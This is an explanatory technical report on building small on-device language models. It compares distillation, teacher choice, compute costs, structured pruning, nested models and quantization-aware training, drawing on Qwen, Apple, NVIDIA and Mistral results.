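Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all three tests with a tenth of the computing. At $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, its 1,800 hours would cost about $4,000 to $7,000, compared with $36,000 to $72,000 for reinforcement learning. The distillation figure doesn't include making the teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model whose own reinforcement learning raised its AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1. A company can reuse that expensive training in every smaller model it distils, so the saving grows with the number of smaller models.

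The Qwen team also argues that distillation enables the student to solve new problems, while reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable. As evidence, the team measured the share of problems the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Distillation raised this share from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each contest year has 30 problems, so each gain is only one extra problem. The gains in average accuracy are much stronger evidence for distillation.

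A student model's size matters even with a good teacher. Three Qwen3 models went through the same distillation process and were tested on AIME 2024 in reasoning mode, where a model works through a problem at length before answering. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.8%, the 1.7-billion model 48.3% and the 0.6-billion model 10.7%.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Xiaomi has since used the method in post-training its large MiMo models, and the Chinese developer Zhipu did the same for GLM-5, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper's experiments show that choosing the teacher with the highest score can fail completely.

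In one experiment, the same student, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, was trained separately with two teachers. The first teacher was the same model after additional reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them on maths problems. The second teacher had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher, but it had been through the same original training as the student, and the student didn't improve with it.

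Li and colleagues then reversed the experiment, using the model with the additional reinforcement learning as the student. Training it to imitate either the 7-billion-parameter teacher or its own earlier version returned its performance to roughly the level before that reinforcement learning. This happened with the larger teacher even though it scored higher than the student.

The researchers conclude that a useful teacher needs abilities that the student's training didn't already cover, and must reason similarly enough to the student for its feedback to work. The failing teacher's grades were still informative. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it graded the correct one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. The researchers suspect its corrections to individual tokens pulled the student's weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled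 out, but they haven't tested this. The experiments used small models and contest maths, so the result may not carry over to a phone model that mostly summarises messages. Still, a device maker can't assume that a much larger model trained on the same data will be a good teacher.

Training a student on its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation can reduce a mismatch between the two. Li and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter teacher write 200,000 answers and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on them before starting on-policy distillation. This student ended up clearly better than one that went straight to the on-policy phase, which supports the order Qwen uses. Part of the gain may come from the extra training itself, since the other student got no additional training in its place.

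The choice of prompts also affects the student's scores, which rose when maths problems were phrased as they had been in the teacher's own training, and when the same problems were used. A company that trained its own teacher already has those prompts, while a licensee would have to ask for them. Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other prompts, because the student's answers otherwise become too uniform.

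On-policy distillation also works less well on long answers. Li and colleagues let the student begin a solution and had the teacher finish it. After 1,000 tokens of the student's work, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points, because the text had drifted so far from what the teacher would have written that the teacher's feedback was of little use. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at 10,000 and above. Most phone features produce much shorter text, so this limit matters more for models that reason at length or carry out multi-step tasks.

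Memory is another constraint. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, comparing the full vocabulary at every position of a 10,000-token answer would mean 1.5 billion probabilities, or 3 GB at 16 bits each. Li and colleagues found the full comparison unnecessary. Scoring only the token the student chose worked about as well as comparing the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Comparing only the single most likely token did clearly worse.

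The newest work, *Beyond Passive Imitation* (November 2026), applies the method earlier, in mid-training, which comes between the main pre-training and post-training. At selected points in ordinary text, the student generates its own continuation, and the teacher scores the student's 16 most likely tokens at each step. The scoring needs no correct answers to check against, so a developer can use the method on ordinary prose as well as on maths and code.

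### Apple's 2024 recipe

Apple's two technical reports describe distillation during the pre-training of models the company shipped. This pre-training used far more text than the Qwen experiment did.

The 2024 report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes a phone model with roughly 3 billion parameters. Apple cut it down from a 6.4-billion-parameter model, then trained it on 6.3 trillion tokens using a teacher model. At each position, the training target gave a weight of 0.9 to the teacher's top prediction and 0.1 to the token that came next in the text, instead of using the teacher's full probabilities.

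In the tea example, the teacher's top choice is "cup". If the text also has "cup", the target is the same as in ordinary training. If the text has "mug", the target becomes 0.9 for "cup" and 0.1 for "mug", so the student learns mostly to predict the teacher's choice. This method discards the teacher's ranking of the other words but takes far less storage. Each position needs only one token number, which fits in two bytes, so the targets for the whole run would take up about 13 terabytes.

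Apple reports that distillation raised the model's score by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and by about 3% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The teacher's ranking of the less likely words can't explain the improvement, because the student wasn't trained on it. A better explanation in this case is that distillation removed noise from the training text, so less of the student's training went into predicting writers' unusual choices.

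An appendix gives separate results for pruning and distillation, from several 3-billion-parameter models that Apple trained on an early version of its data. Apple's "CoreEn" score is the average of nine English-language tests, mainly of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

| Method | Training cost | MMLU | GSM8K | CoreEn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.5× | 34.6 | 12.7 | 59.8 |
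| Pruning | 1× | 42.9 | 13.5 | 61.0 |
| Distillation | 1× | 44.9 | 11.0 | 58.1 |
| Both | 1× | 49.3 | 16.8 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary training | 5× | 45.4 | 16.9 | 60.3 |

Distillation alone raised the MMLU score by about 10 points over a model that trained 50% longer, but lowered the scores on GSM8K and CoreEn. Distillation combined with pruning scored higher on MMLU than ordinary training with five times the computing, nearly tied with it on GSM8K and scored slightly lower on CoreEn. The table makes distillation look somewhat better than it was, because it counts the student's training steps but leaves out the teacher. MMLU offers four answers per question, so guessing scores 25, and the weakest model scored less than 10 points above that.

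After the main phase, Apple trained the phone model on another trillion tokens with more maths and code, and found that distillation didn't help there. Apple doesn't explain why. Perhaps the true next token in carefully chosen maths and code is usually the right one, so replacing it with the teacher's guess does more harm. Without distillation, this phase raised the model's score on GSM8K, a maths test, from 27 to 43, a much bigger gain than the 3% from the teacher.

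### Growing the teacher from the student

Training a large teacher from scratch just for one small model is expensive. Apple's 2025 report, also called *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a cheaper method, in which Apple trained the small model first and then built the teacher from it.

Apple first trained its dense phone model conventionally on about 14 trillion tokens. It then turned a copy into a mixture of experts through sparse upcycling. This technique creates the experts by duplicating a layer's feed-forward block, which holds most of the layer's weights, and adds a small router that picks the experts for each token. The experts start out identical and gradually specialise as training continues. Apple did this in every second layer, with 64 experts, and trained the enlarged model on 1 trillion tokens of high-quality text.

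Apple used this enlarged model as the teacher. It went back to the point where the phone model had completed 90% of its training and repeated the last 10%, about 1.4 trillion tokens, with a distillation loss. The teacher therefore processed 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 14 trillion, and because it was a mixture of experts, it used only part of its weights for each token.

Apple says the new process cut the cost of training the teacher by 90%. That is plausible, because the teacher started from the phone model and was trained on only 1 trillion more tokens, about 7% of a full 14-trillion-token run. Repeating part of the student's training added roughly 10% to the computation of the original run, before counting the teacher's calculations. Apple also says the process improved the phone model and made pruning unnecessary. Its description of the recipe gives no scores for the improvement, so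 the quality claim has less support than the one from 2024.

Apple did not describe its server model as the pre-training teacher in either year, and in 2025 it trained that model separately. A device maker can therefore get a teacher for its phone model without building a frontier model, provided it can already train a good small one. The upcycled teacher has the same origin as its student, which should help with the compatibility that Li and colleagues found important. But it also learned from mostly the same data, which made teachers less useful in their experiments. Apple's extra trillion tokens and the teacher's greater capacity may have made up for that, but Li and colleagues studied a different stage of training and didn't test such a case.

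Apple has also trained its models on text generated by teacher models. In 2024 its post-training included a "teacher committee", a group of models whose best answers became training material. In 2025 it used a teacher model to generate questions and answers about charts, tables and specialist images.

### The missing report on the 2026 models

Much less is known about the current generation. In June 2026, Apple promised a technical report for "later this summer", but it hadn't published one as of early December. Its June overview leaves out the distillation step, so outsiders don't know whether Apple's student models learned from Gemini's probabilities, from text Gemini generated or from Gemini's grading of the students' own answers. They also don't know at which stage of training this happened.

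For *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) observed AFM 3 Core Advanced running on a Mac in October. Apple hadn't published a model card, so he measured which files the model read, how much memory it held and how it divided text into tokens. He found that it uses the same 262,144-token vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. With this vocabulary, Apple could train its model to match the probabilities of a Google teacher that also uses it, token by token. But Apple may have adopted the vocabulary for other reasons, such as its coverage of many languages.

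## When training a teacher is worth the computing it costs

Most of the gains described so far exclude the computing used to train the teacher. In the most thorough study of this question so far, Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with training the small model directly, using the same amount of computing.

### A formula for the student's quality

The researchers trained their models on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one group of experiments, they kept six teachers fixed and varied the students' size and training length. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. They fitted a separate formula to 73 models trained without a teacher, to predict how well a student of any size could perform alone.

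From 697 distillation runs they derived a formula that predicts the student's cross-entropy to within about 1%. It starts from the teacher's cross-entropy and adds a gap:

*S* = *T* + *T*^(−*a*) × [1 + (*T* ÷ *dR*)^(1/*f*)]^(−*cf*) × (*A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β)^γ

Here *S* and *T* are the cross-entropies of the student and the teacher. *N* is the student's parameter count, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and *R* is the cross-entropy the same student would reach on that many tokens without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks the gap between student and teacher as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The square bracket, which compares *T* with *R*, keeps the gap near zero for a weak teacher, which the student can copy almost perfectly, and lets the gap widen as the teacher improves.

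Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training length matter only through the teacher's cross-entropy, so neither appears in the formula. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are interchangeable if they predict text equally well.

### Four ways to count the teacher's cost

Distillation can require computing in three places:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D* + 2 × *M* × *D* + 6 × *M* × *K*,

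where *M* is the teacher's parameter count and *K* is the number of tokens in its own training. The first term is the student's training. The second is the cost of running the teacher over the student's text to produce logits, and the third is the teacher's training. (The paper uses a slightly more exact count, because the simple one underestimates the work in small models that read long texts.) Producing logits takes a third as much computing per parameter as training, so the logits cost as much as the student's entire training once the teacher is three times the student's size.

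Which terms a company should count depends on what else it does with the teacher.

| Scenario | Teacher's training | Logits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Free | Free | The teacher exists and its logits are already in storage |
| Teacher inference | Free | Counted | The company needs the teacher anyway, for example on its servers |
| Teacher pretraining | Counted | Free | The company trains a teacher and reuses its stored logits for many students |
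| Teacher pretraining and inference | Counted | Counted | The company trains a teacher for a single student |

A company that has no teacher and wants just one small model should train that model directly. For the same total computing, direct training gives a lower cross-entropy than training a teacher and distilling it, until the computing budget is so large that the two methods tie. This holds even if the computing needed to produce the teacher's logits isn't counted. Distillation can do better when the company doesn't have to count the computing used to train the teacher, but only up to a certain amount of computing, which grows with the size of the student.

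The limit exists because a model's size determines the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, and a teacher doesn't lower that minimum. A good teacher helps the student approach it with less text. A small student gets close to its minimum sooner, so its teacher stops being useful sooner. A badly chosen teacher can keep the student above its minimum however long it trains.

### A 3-billion-parameter example

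Apple's 2025 phone model, with about 3 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, makes a realistic student. As calculated earlier, training it directly takes about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose the teacher is a dense model with 30 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens:

teacher's training: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

logits for all 14 trillion tokens: 2 × (30 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

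The last column of the table gives the number of tokens on which the company could train the student directly with the same computing.

| What the company has to count | Total FLOP | Compared with direct training | Equivalent direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 2.5 × 10²³ | 1.0× | 14 trillion tokens |
| Student, and logits for the last 10% of tokens | 3.4 × 10²³ | 1.3× | 19 trillion |
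| Student and all logits | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.3× | 61 trillion |
| Student and teacher's training | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 11× | 154 trillion |
| Student, all logits and teacher's training | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 14× | 201 trillion |

If the teacher has no other use, the project takes 14 times as much computing as direct training. At the chip rents assumed earlier, that would be roughly $9–17 million instead of about $1 million. If the teacher is already in use as a server model, the project takes 4.3 times as much computing as direct training, because producing the teacher's logits takes over three times as much as training the student. Producing logits from a mixture of experts such as Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro, with 18 billion active parameters, would take 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as training the student.

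Using an existing teacher only for the last 10% of the tokens adds a third to the compute needed for direct training. Apple did something similar in 2025, with a teacher that it grew from the phone model itself using little compute. Busbridge and colleagues suggest distilling first and ending with ordinary training, because direct training is more efficient when the loss is close to its floor, but they didn't test this. The practical advantage of Apple's order is that the company doesn't need the teacher until the student is nearly finished.

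A company that needed a teacher for only one student would be unwise to choose one with 30 billion parameters. When all the computing is counted, the best teacher in the paper's calculations is at most slightly larger than the student and is trained for a long time on a large compute budget. A 4-billion-parameter teacher trained on 14 trillion tokens would bring the total down to 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2.8 times the compute needed for direct training. By the paper's result, the company would still get a lower cross-entropy by using all of that compute to train the student directly.

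### Why a better teacher can make a worse student

In the formula, improving the teacher lowers its cross-entropy, which helps the student, but also widens the gap between the two. If a new teacher's cross-entropy is 0.10 lower and the gap grows by 0.06, the student's cross-entropy falls by 0.04. If the gap grows by 0.12 instead, the student's cross-entropy rises by 0.02. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher produces a weaker student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

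Busbridge and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified mathematical setting. The teacher and the student each approximate a target by adding up weighted components, with a limit on the total weight. The student can use only the first *n* components. Until the teacher also has *n*, each component it gains either helps the student or makes no difference. Beyond that, the teacher shifts weight to components the student lacks, and eventually leaves too little on those they share. In experiments with small neural networks, giving a large teacher more training data could also harm the student, so size isn't the only cause.

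An earlier rule was that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the student's size, or 7.5 billion parameters for a 3-billion-parameter phone model. In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) derived the rule from teachers with fewer than 3 billion parameters, then made 3-billion-parameter students from larger models. The student made from a 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.5 on DROP, a reading test, while the student made from a 13-billion-parameter model scored 18.9. But they made each student by pruning its teacher, and the larger model lost a bigger share of its weights, which may explain part of the difference. Busbridge and colleagues treat the rule as a special case that holds when each teacher has had the most efficient amount of training for its size.

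The effect also appears in commercial models. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French developer Mistral made models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters from an existing one with 24 billion. During pre-training, the 24-billion-parameter model was a better teacher for the 14-billion-parameter student than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, even ignoring the extra computing the larger teacher needs. In post-training, however, the students gained more from the stronger Medium family.

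In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) measured the gap in more detail. They trained 24 teachers and used each to distil a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The table gives the average relative change in the student's accuracy on 15 tests, compared with the same student trained without a teacher.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7-billion teacher | 1.7-billion teacher | 3.8-billion teacher | 8-billion teacher |
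|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

With more training, the 8-billion-parameter teacher became a better model but a worse teacher. The differences are small and somewhat noisy, and Lu and Liu chose the best of six mixing weights for each teacher, which slightly favours distillation. Still, the results contradict part of the Apple study. A teacher's cross-entropy predicted how well the student would do on text like its training data, but not on other text or on the tests. A company that chooses its teacher by cross-entropy alone could therefore choose a poor one.

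These gains also don't account for the computing used to train the teacher. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens scored 43.2% on the tests. Its same-sized student improved from 40.1% to roughly 42%, so a company that had trained both would do better to ship the teacher.

A frontier-sized teacher is expensive to run and may be worse than a medium-sized one for pre-training a phone model. A company that owns a frontier model would probably do better to pre-train with a smaller model from the same family and save the large one for post-training, as Mistral did.

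### Stored logits and scarce text

Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Distilled Pretraining* that comparisons that give each method equal computing don't reflect how companies work. A developer can save the teacher's logits during training, when the teacher has to calculate them anyway. It can also produce them later, on cheaper chips that don't need fast links between them.

Storing the logits is feasible. Busbridge and colleagues kept only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and gave the true next token 30% of the weight in training, and the student was as good as one trained on the full list. At about 5 bytes per entry, the logits for 14 trillion tokens would fill about 9,000 terabytes. But this removes only the computing needed for the logits. In the example, the total falls from 14 to 11 times the computing needed for direct training, so training a teacher for one student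 is still not worthwhile. The objection is much stronger for a company that would have trained the teacher anyway.

Goyal and colleagues also argue that text will become scarcer than computing. Direct training can match the example's most compute-intensive case only if the company has about 201 trillion tokens of useful text. Qwen3, one of the larger known runs, used 36 trillion, and repeating the same text many times is a poor substitute. To test distillation when text is limited, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 1 trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens, with and without the teacher. The student trained with the teacher generally did better on standard tests. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also finds that a model can benefit from distilling itself when data is the limit.

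More text might not help much anyway. For a 3-billion-parameter student, the Apple study's formula for direct training gives a cross-entropy of about 1.95 after 14 trillion tokens, 1.93 after 201 trillion and 1.92 after an unlimited number. These figures are rough extrapolations, since even 14 trillion tokens is 27 times the longest run in the study. If they are roughly right, a phone model trained on 14 trillion tokens is already close to its lowest possible cross-entropy, and neither a teacher nor more text can lower it much. Training a teacher would then be worth the computing only if it improved particular abilities.

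By that standard, distillation in pre-training has a mixed record. Goyal and colleagues gave two students 16 attempts at each problem in a school-level maths test. The distilled student solved 27% of the problems at least once and the other solved 23%, although they did equally well with one attempt. But distillation made the students worse at some tasks that require finding and copying information from the text they are given. These tasks often have only one right token to copy, so a teacher that gives some probability to other tokens adds noise. This could be a drawback on phones, where message summaries have to reproduce names, dates and amounts exactly.

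Using one teacher for several students can greatly reduce the text needed to train them. Mistral trained its small models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and computing its teacher's logits would take about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 8.6 × 10²³ to train Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion. *Ministral 3* reports that the 3-billion model scored well above the Qwen model on the MATH test (60.1 against 40.5) and slightly below it on a general knowledge test (73.5 against 75.9). The compute comparison favours Mistral because it leaves out the training of the larger models from which the 3-billion model inherited weights.

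### Reasoning ability

The Apple study measured how well models predict web text. Most of its models scored close to chance on maths and broad knowledge tests, so its formula can't show whether training a teacher for reasoning is worth the computing. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also says the result applies only to pre-training on existing text. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training.

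Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied that later stage in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They took five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and improved each one's maths with reinforcement learning. They then used each improved model as a teacher to train all five original models by on-policy distillation.

Larger teachers helped only up to about the size of the student. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% accuracy with a 3-billion teacher, 39.0% with a 7-billion teacher and 37.7% with a 14-billion teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student, the closest in size to a phone model, did better with a 3-billion teacher than with a 7-billion one. When student and teacher were the same size, distillation came within half a percentage point of reinforcement learning applied directly to the student. A company with one small model would therefore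 have gained almost nothing by training a separate teacher. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between teachers may be due to chance.

In the Qwen team's experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student, by contrast, distilling from a much larger teacher beat direct reinforcement learning by several points. Qwen's large teachers had much broader training, while Bao and colleagues trained all their teachers on the same roughly 14,800 maths problems. This fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that a useful teacher has abilities the student's own training didn't cover.

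A smaller model can also teach a larger one, and whenever it did, the student became more accurate than its teacher. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with one of its own size. A device maker could therefore run reinforcement learning on its phone-sized model and use the result to teach its server model, though it would lose some quality compared with using a server-sized teacher.

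## Making the model smaller by pruning and quantization

Distillation improves a small model but doesn't shrink it. Pruning reduces the number of weights, and quantization reduces the number of bits per weight. Phone makers can hardly avoid quantization, because even a small model takes up too much of a phone's memory at 16 bits per weight. Pruning is optional, and Apple dropped it in 2025.

### Structured and unstructured pruning

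Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in the model. Structured pruning removes whole units. A unit can be a neuron, a layer, an attention head (a part of a layer that looks up relevant earlier tokens) or an embedding channel (one of the numbers that represent each token inside the model).

Each neuron in a feed-forward block has a row of weights in one matrix and a matching column in the next. Pruning the neuron deletes both, leaving two smaller matrices that need less memory and computation on any chip. Setting scattered weights to zero instead leaves the matrices the same shape, so the chip still has to multiply by the zeros unless it has circuits for skipping them.

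After unstructured pruning, the model file has to record which weights are zero, which takes about one bit per weight. If half the weights are zero, a 16-bit model shrinks from 16 to an average of 9 bits per weight (8 for the surviving weights and 1 for the record), but a 2-bit model stays at 2 bits (1 and 1). Phone models are heavily quantized, so unstructured pruning saves them little memory.

### Score, cut and retrain

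NVIDIA has published the most detailed tests of structured pruning, beginning with *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran 1,024 text samples through a 15-billion-parameter model and recorded how strongly each neuron, head and channel responded, which takes little compute because it needs no gradients. They then removed the units with the weakest responses. One way they ranked whole layers was to remove each in turn and measure how much worse the model predicted text.

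The researchers then listed the model shapes that fitted their size limit, fewer than 20 in all. Before choosing one, they briefly retrained each by distillation on 1.8 billion tokens, with the unpruned model as the teacher. The table compares several ways of cutting the model to about 8 billion parameters. The gap is the KL divergence from the teacher.

| Units removed | Gap before retraining | Gap after retraining | Cross-entropy after retraining |
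|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, heads and channels | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| Neurons, heads, channels and layers | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
| Neurons and heads | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| Layers only | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |
| None (8-billion model with random weights) | 12.27 | 2.34 | 3.953 |

Removing only neurons and heads gave the best results before retraining, but removing channels as well gave better results afterwards. A company that chooses a model's shape right after pruning could therefore choose the wrong one. The last row shows how large a head start pruning gives, though 1.8 billion tokens is far too few to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch.

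NVIDIA's pruned 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.8 on MMLU after retraining on 94 billion tokens, compared with 66.6 for its parent. An older NVIDIA model of the same size, trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7. NVIDIA's claim that pruning beats training from scratch by up to 16% matches this comparison with an older model, so some of the gain may come from better data.

The saving also looks smaller once the parent model's training is counted. Each pruned model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than a model trained from scratch, but producing the whole family of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters took only 1.8 times less compute. The 15-billion-parameter parent still has to be trained in full, so the saving is limited to about (15 + 8 + 4) ÷ 15 = 1.8 times.

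### Pruning someone else's model

A device maker can avoid the cost of training a parent model by pruning an open-weight one. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Meta's Llama 3.1 from 8 to 4.5 billion parameters in two ways. They narrowed all 32 layers in one version and kept 16 layers at full width in the other.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Speed compared with original |
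|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 billion | 65.3 | 48.6 | 1.0× |
| Narrower layers | 60.5 | 41.2 | 1.8× |
| Half the layers | 58.7 | 16.8 | 2.7× |

Halving the number of layers made the model much worse at maths. Instruction training later closed much of the gap, but the narrower model still scored 79.8 on GSM8K against 71.1 for the shallower one, and it looks like the better choice for most purposes. The shallower model was faster because a chip has to process layers one after another, but NVIDIA measured this with its own data-centre software. On a phone, speed is usually limited by how fast the chip can fetch the weights, so two models of equal size would probably differ less in speed.

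NVIDIA didn't have Meta's training data, and the original model was a poor teacher on different text, so the team first trained it on about 100 billion tokens of the new data. By the usual formula, that took 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly more than the 4.0 × 10²¹ needed to retrain the pruned model using the teacher. At the chip rents assumed earlier, the two steps together would cost about $20,000 to $45,000, compared with around $1 million for training Apple's 3-billion-parameter model directly. The lower estimate excludes instruction training and failed attempts, but pruning an open model is still very cheap.

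For small cuts, a developer can manage with even less. Thangarasa, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Data Distillation for Recovering Quality in Pruned Large Language Models*, removed 6 of the 32 layers from the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the block of neighbouring layers that changed the data passing through it least. Fine-tuning the pruned model on ordinary example answers restored it to 81.7% of the original's accuracy. Using versions of those answers rewritten by the original model raised the figure to 91.2%. The researchers think that ordinary answers pull the model away from what it had already learned. Even with the rewritten answers, the model lost almost a tenth of its accuracy after a modest cut that left 6.7 billion parameters.

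### Why Apple stopped pruning

Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes a different way to choose what to cut. Apple started with a 6.4-billion-parameter model and gave each feed-forward neuron a mask, a multiplier between 0 and 1. It trained the masks on 188 billion tokens, with a constraint on how many neurons it could keep, and then removed the rest. Judging by the dimensions Apple published, this removed about two-thirds of the feed-forward neurons. Apple left the attention heads, channels and layers unchanged.

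Starting from the pruned model instead of random weights improved the final benchmark results by 0–2%. In the appendix experiments described earlier, pruning alone gave a clear improvement only on MMLU.

That is a small gain for the computing involved. Apple trained the 6.4-billion-parameter model with the same recipe as its server model. If that included the same 6.3 trillion tokens, the training took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as the main training of the phone model. Using that much computing makes more sense if the larger model was also the teacher, as Apple's description of the phone model as "distilled and pruned from a larger model" suggests.

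Pruning gave Apple's 2024 phone model a better starting point for a full training run. In 2025, Apple used distillation only for the last 10% of training, so the phone model already had a good starting point for distillation, and pruning a larger model would have added unnecessary cost. NVIDIA's approach remains useful to a company that already has a good larger model but no small one.

### Several sizes in one set of weights

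A company that sells both cheap and expensive devices may want several sizes of the same model. A nested model can provide them because it contains smaller models that use some of its weights. In MatFormer, a Google design, the first part of each feed-forward block also works as a smaller block, and training improves the small and large versions together. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) places MatFormer in a line of research that began with image models of adjustable width. Google used MatFormer in Gemma 3n, an open-weight model for phones released in 2025, whose E4B version contains the smaller E2B. Gemma 4 also has versions named E4B and E2B, but they may not be nested.

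NVIDIA has combined nesting with its pruning method. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) put models with 9 and 6 billion parameters inside one with 12 billion. They ranked the units by importance, so that each smaller model uses the highest-ranked ones, and trained a small extra network to decide how many units of each kind to keep. All three sizes learned from the original 12-billion-parameter model. Training took 110 billion tokens, about a seventh of what NVIDIA's earlier pruning method needed to make the two smaller models. At 16 bits, the nested file takes 24 GB, while three separate models would take 54 GB.

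Training several sizes of a model together can hurt the largest one. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) nested 23- and 12-billion-parameter models inside a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The full model became worse when all three sizes got equal shares of the training on long texts, so the team gave it a larger share. They also had a smaller model work through a problem at length and a larger one write the answer. This gave up to 16% higher accuracy and 1.9 times lower delay than the usual method with a single size.

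A nested file is as large as the largest model in it. A phone with room for only the smallest model gains nothing from nesting, although the manufacturer saves on training. Users benefit when their device can hold the whole file and adjust how much of it to use for each request.

### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value from a short list. With 2 bits per weight, the list can hold four values, such as −0.45, −0.15, 0.15 and 0.45. Using 4 bits allows sixteen values, which could, for example, be evenly spaced over the same range.

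| Original weight | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.45 |
| Average error | 0.015 | 0.070 |

The file stores only each value's position in the list. Each position takes 2 bits, compared with 16 for the original weight, so the four weights take 8 bits instead of 64. The file also stores a scale, here the spacing of 0.30, which many weights share. A 3-billion-parameter model takes 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, 1.5 GB at 4 bits and 0.75 GB at 2 bits, plus a little for the scales.

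The scale causes much of the difficulty in quantization. A single unusually large weight spreads the allowed values further apart, so the ordinary weights around it all round to the two middle values. Giving each small group of weights its own scale limits this error but takes more space. One 16-bit scale for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight.

Apple's 2024 phone model used lists of unevenly spaced values. An algorithm chose the 16 values that best fitted each group of up to 100,000 weights. Because so many weights could share one list, the lists took up almost no space. Apple stored some of the less sensitive layers at 2 bits per weight and most of the others at 4. It could reach an average of 3.5 bits without significant loss of quality, but shipped the model at 3.7 because that already fitted the memory limit.

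### Training a model to tolerate rounding

At 2 bits, simply rounding a finished model's weights does too much damage, so Apple's 2025 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describes quantization-aware training. The software keeps the full-precision weights but makes every prediction with the rounded ones:

rounded weight = *s* × (the value in {−1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5} nearest to weight ÷ *s*),

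where *s* is the scale. The model's error then includes the effect of rounding, and training can reduce it. In the example, the weight −0.32 rounds to −0.45. If that makes the prediction worse, training can push the weight just past −0.30, after which it rounds to −0.15.

A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero and can't show which way to adjust the weight. The software therefore calculates the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. This approximation, called a straight-through estimator, works well enough in practice.

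Training also sets the scale, through

*s* = *f* × (largest absolute weight) ÷ *q*,

where *q* is the top value on the list. By lowering *f*, training can sacrifice accuracy on a few extreme weights to represent the rest better. Apple found the process much more delicate than ordinary training. It needed a good starting value for *f* and lower learning rates. Values balanced around zero also caused fewer sudden jumps in the error than the list −2, −1, 0, 1.

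Apple then recovers some of the remaining loss with adapters, which it adds to each layer and stores at 16 bits. An adapter replaces a large correction matrix with the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 weights, an adapter of rank 16 has about 98,000 weights, about 1% as many as the full matrix. Training the adapters for the 2024 model took about 10 billion tokens, roughly 0.15% of the original training. Apple used these recovery adapters as the starting point for the ones that specialise the model for features such as summaries, so the recovery adapters take up no extra memory on the phone.

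### What Apple's models lost

Apple's 2025 report gives scores before and after all these steps, including the adapters. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device | 16 | 67.8 | 85.1 |
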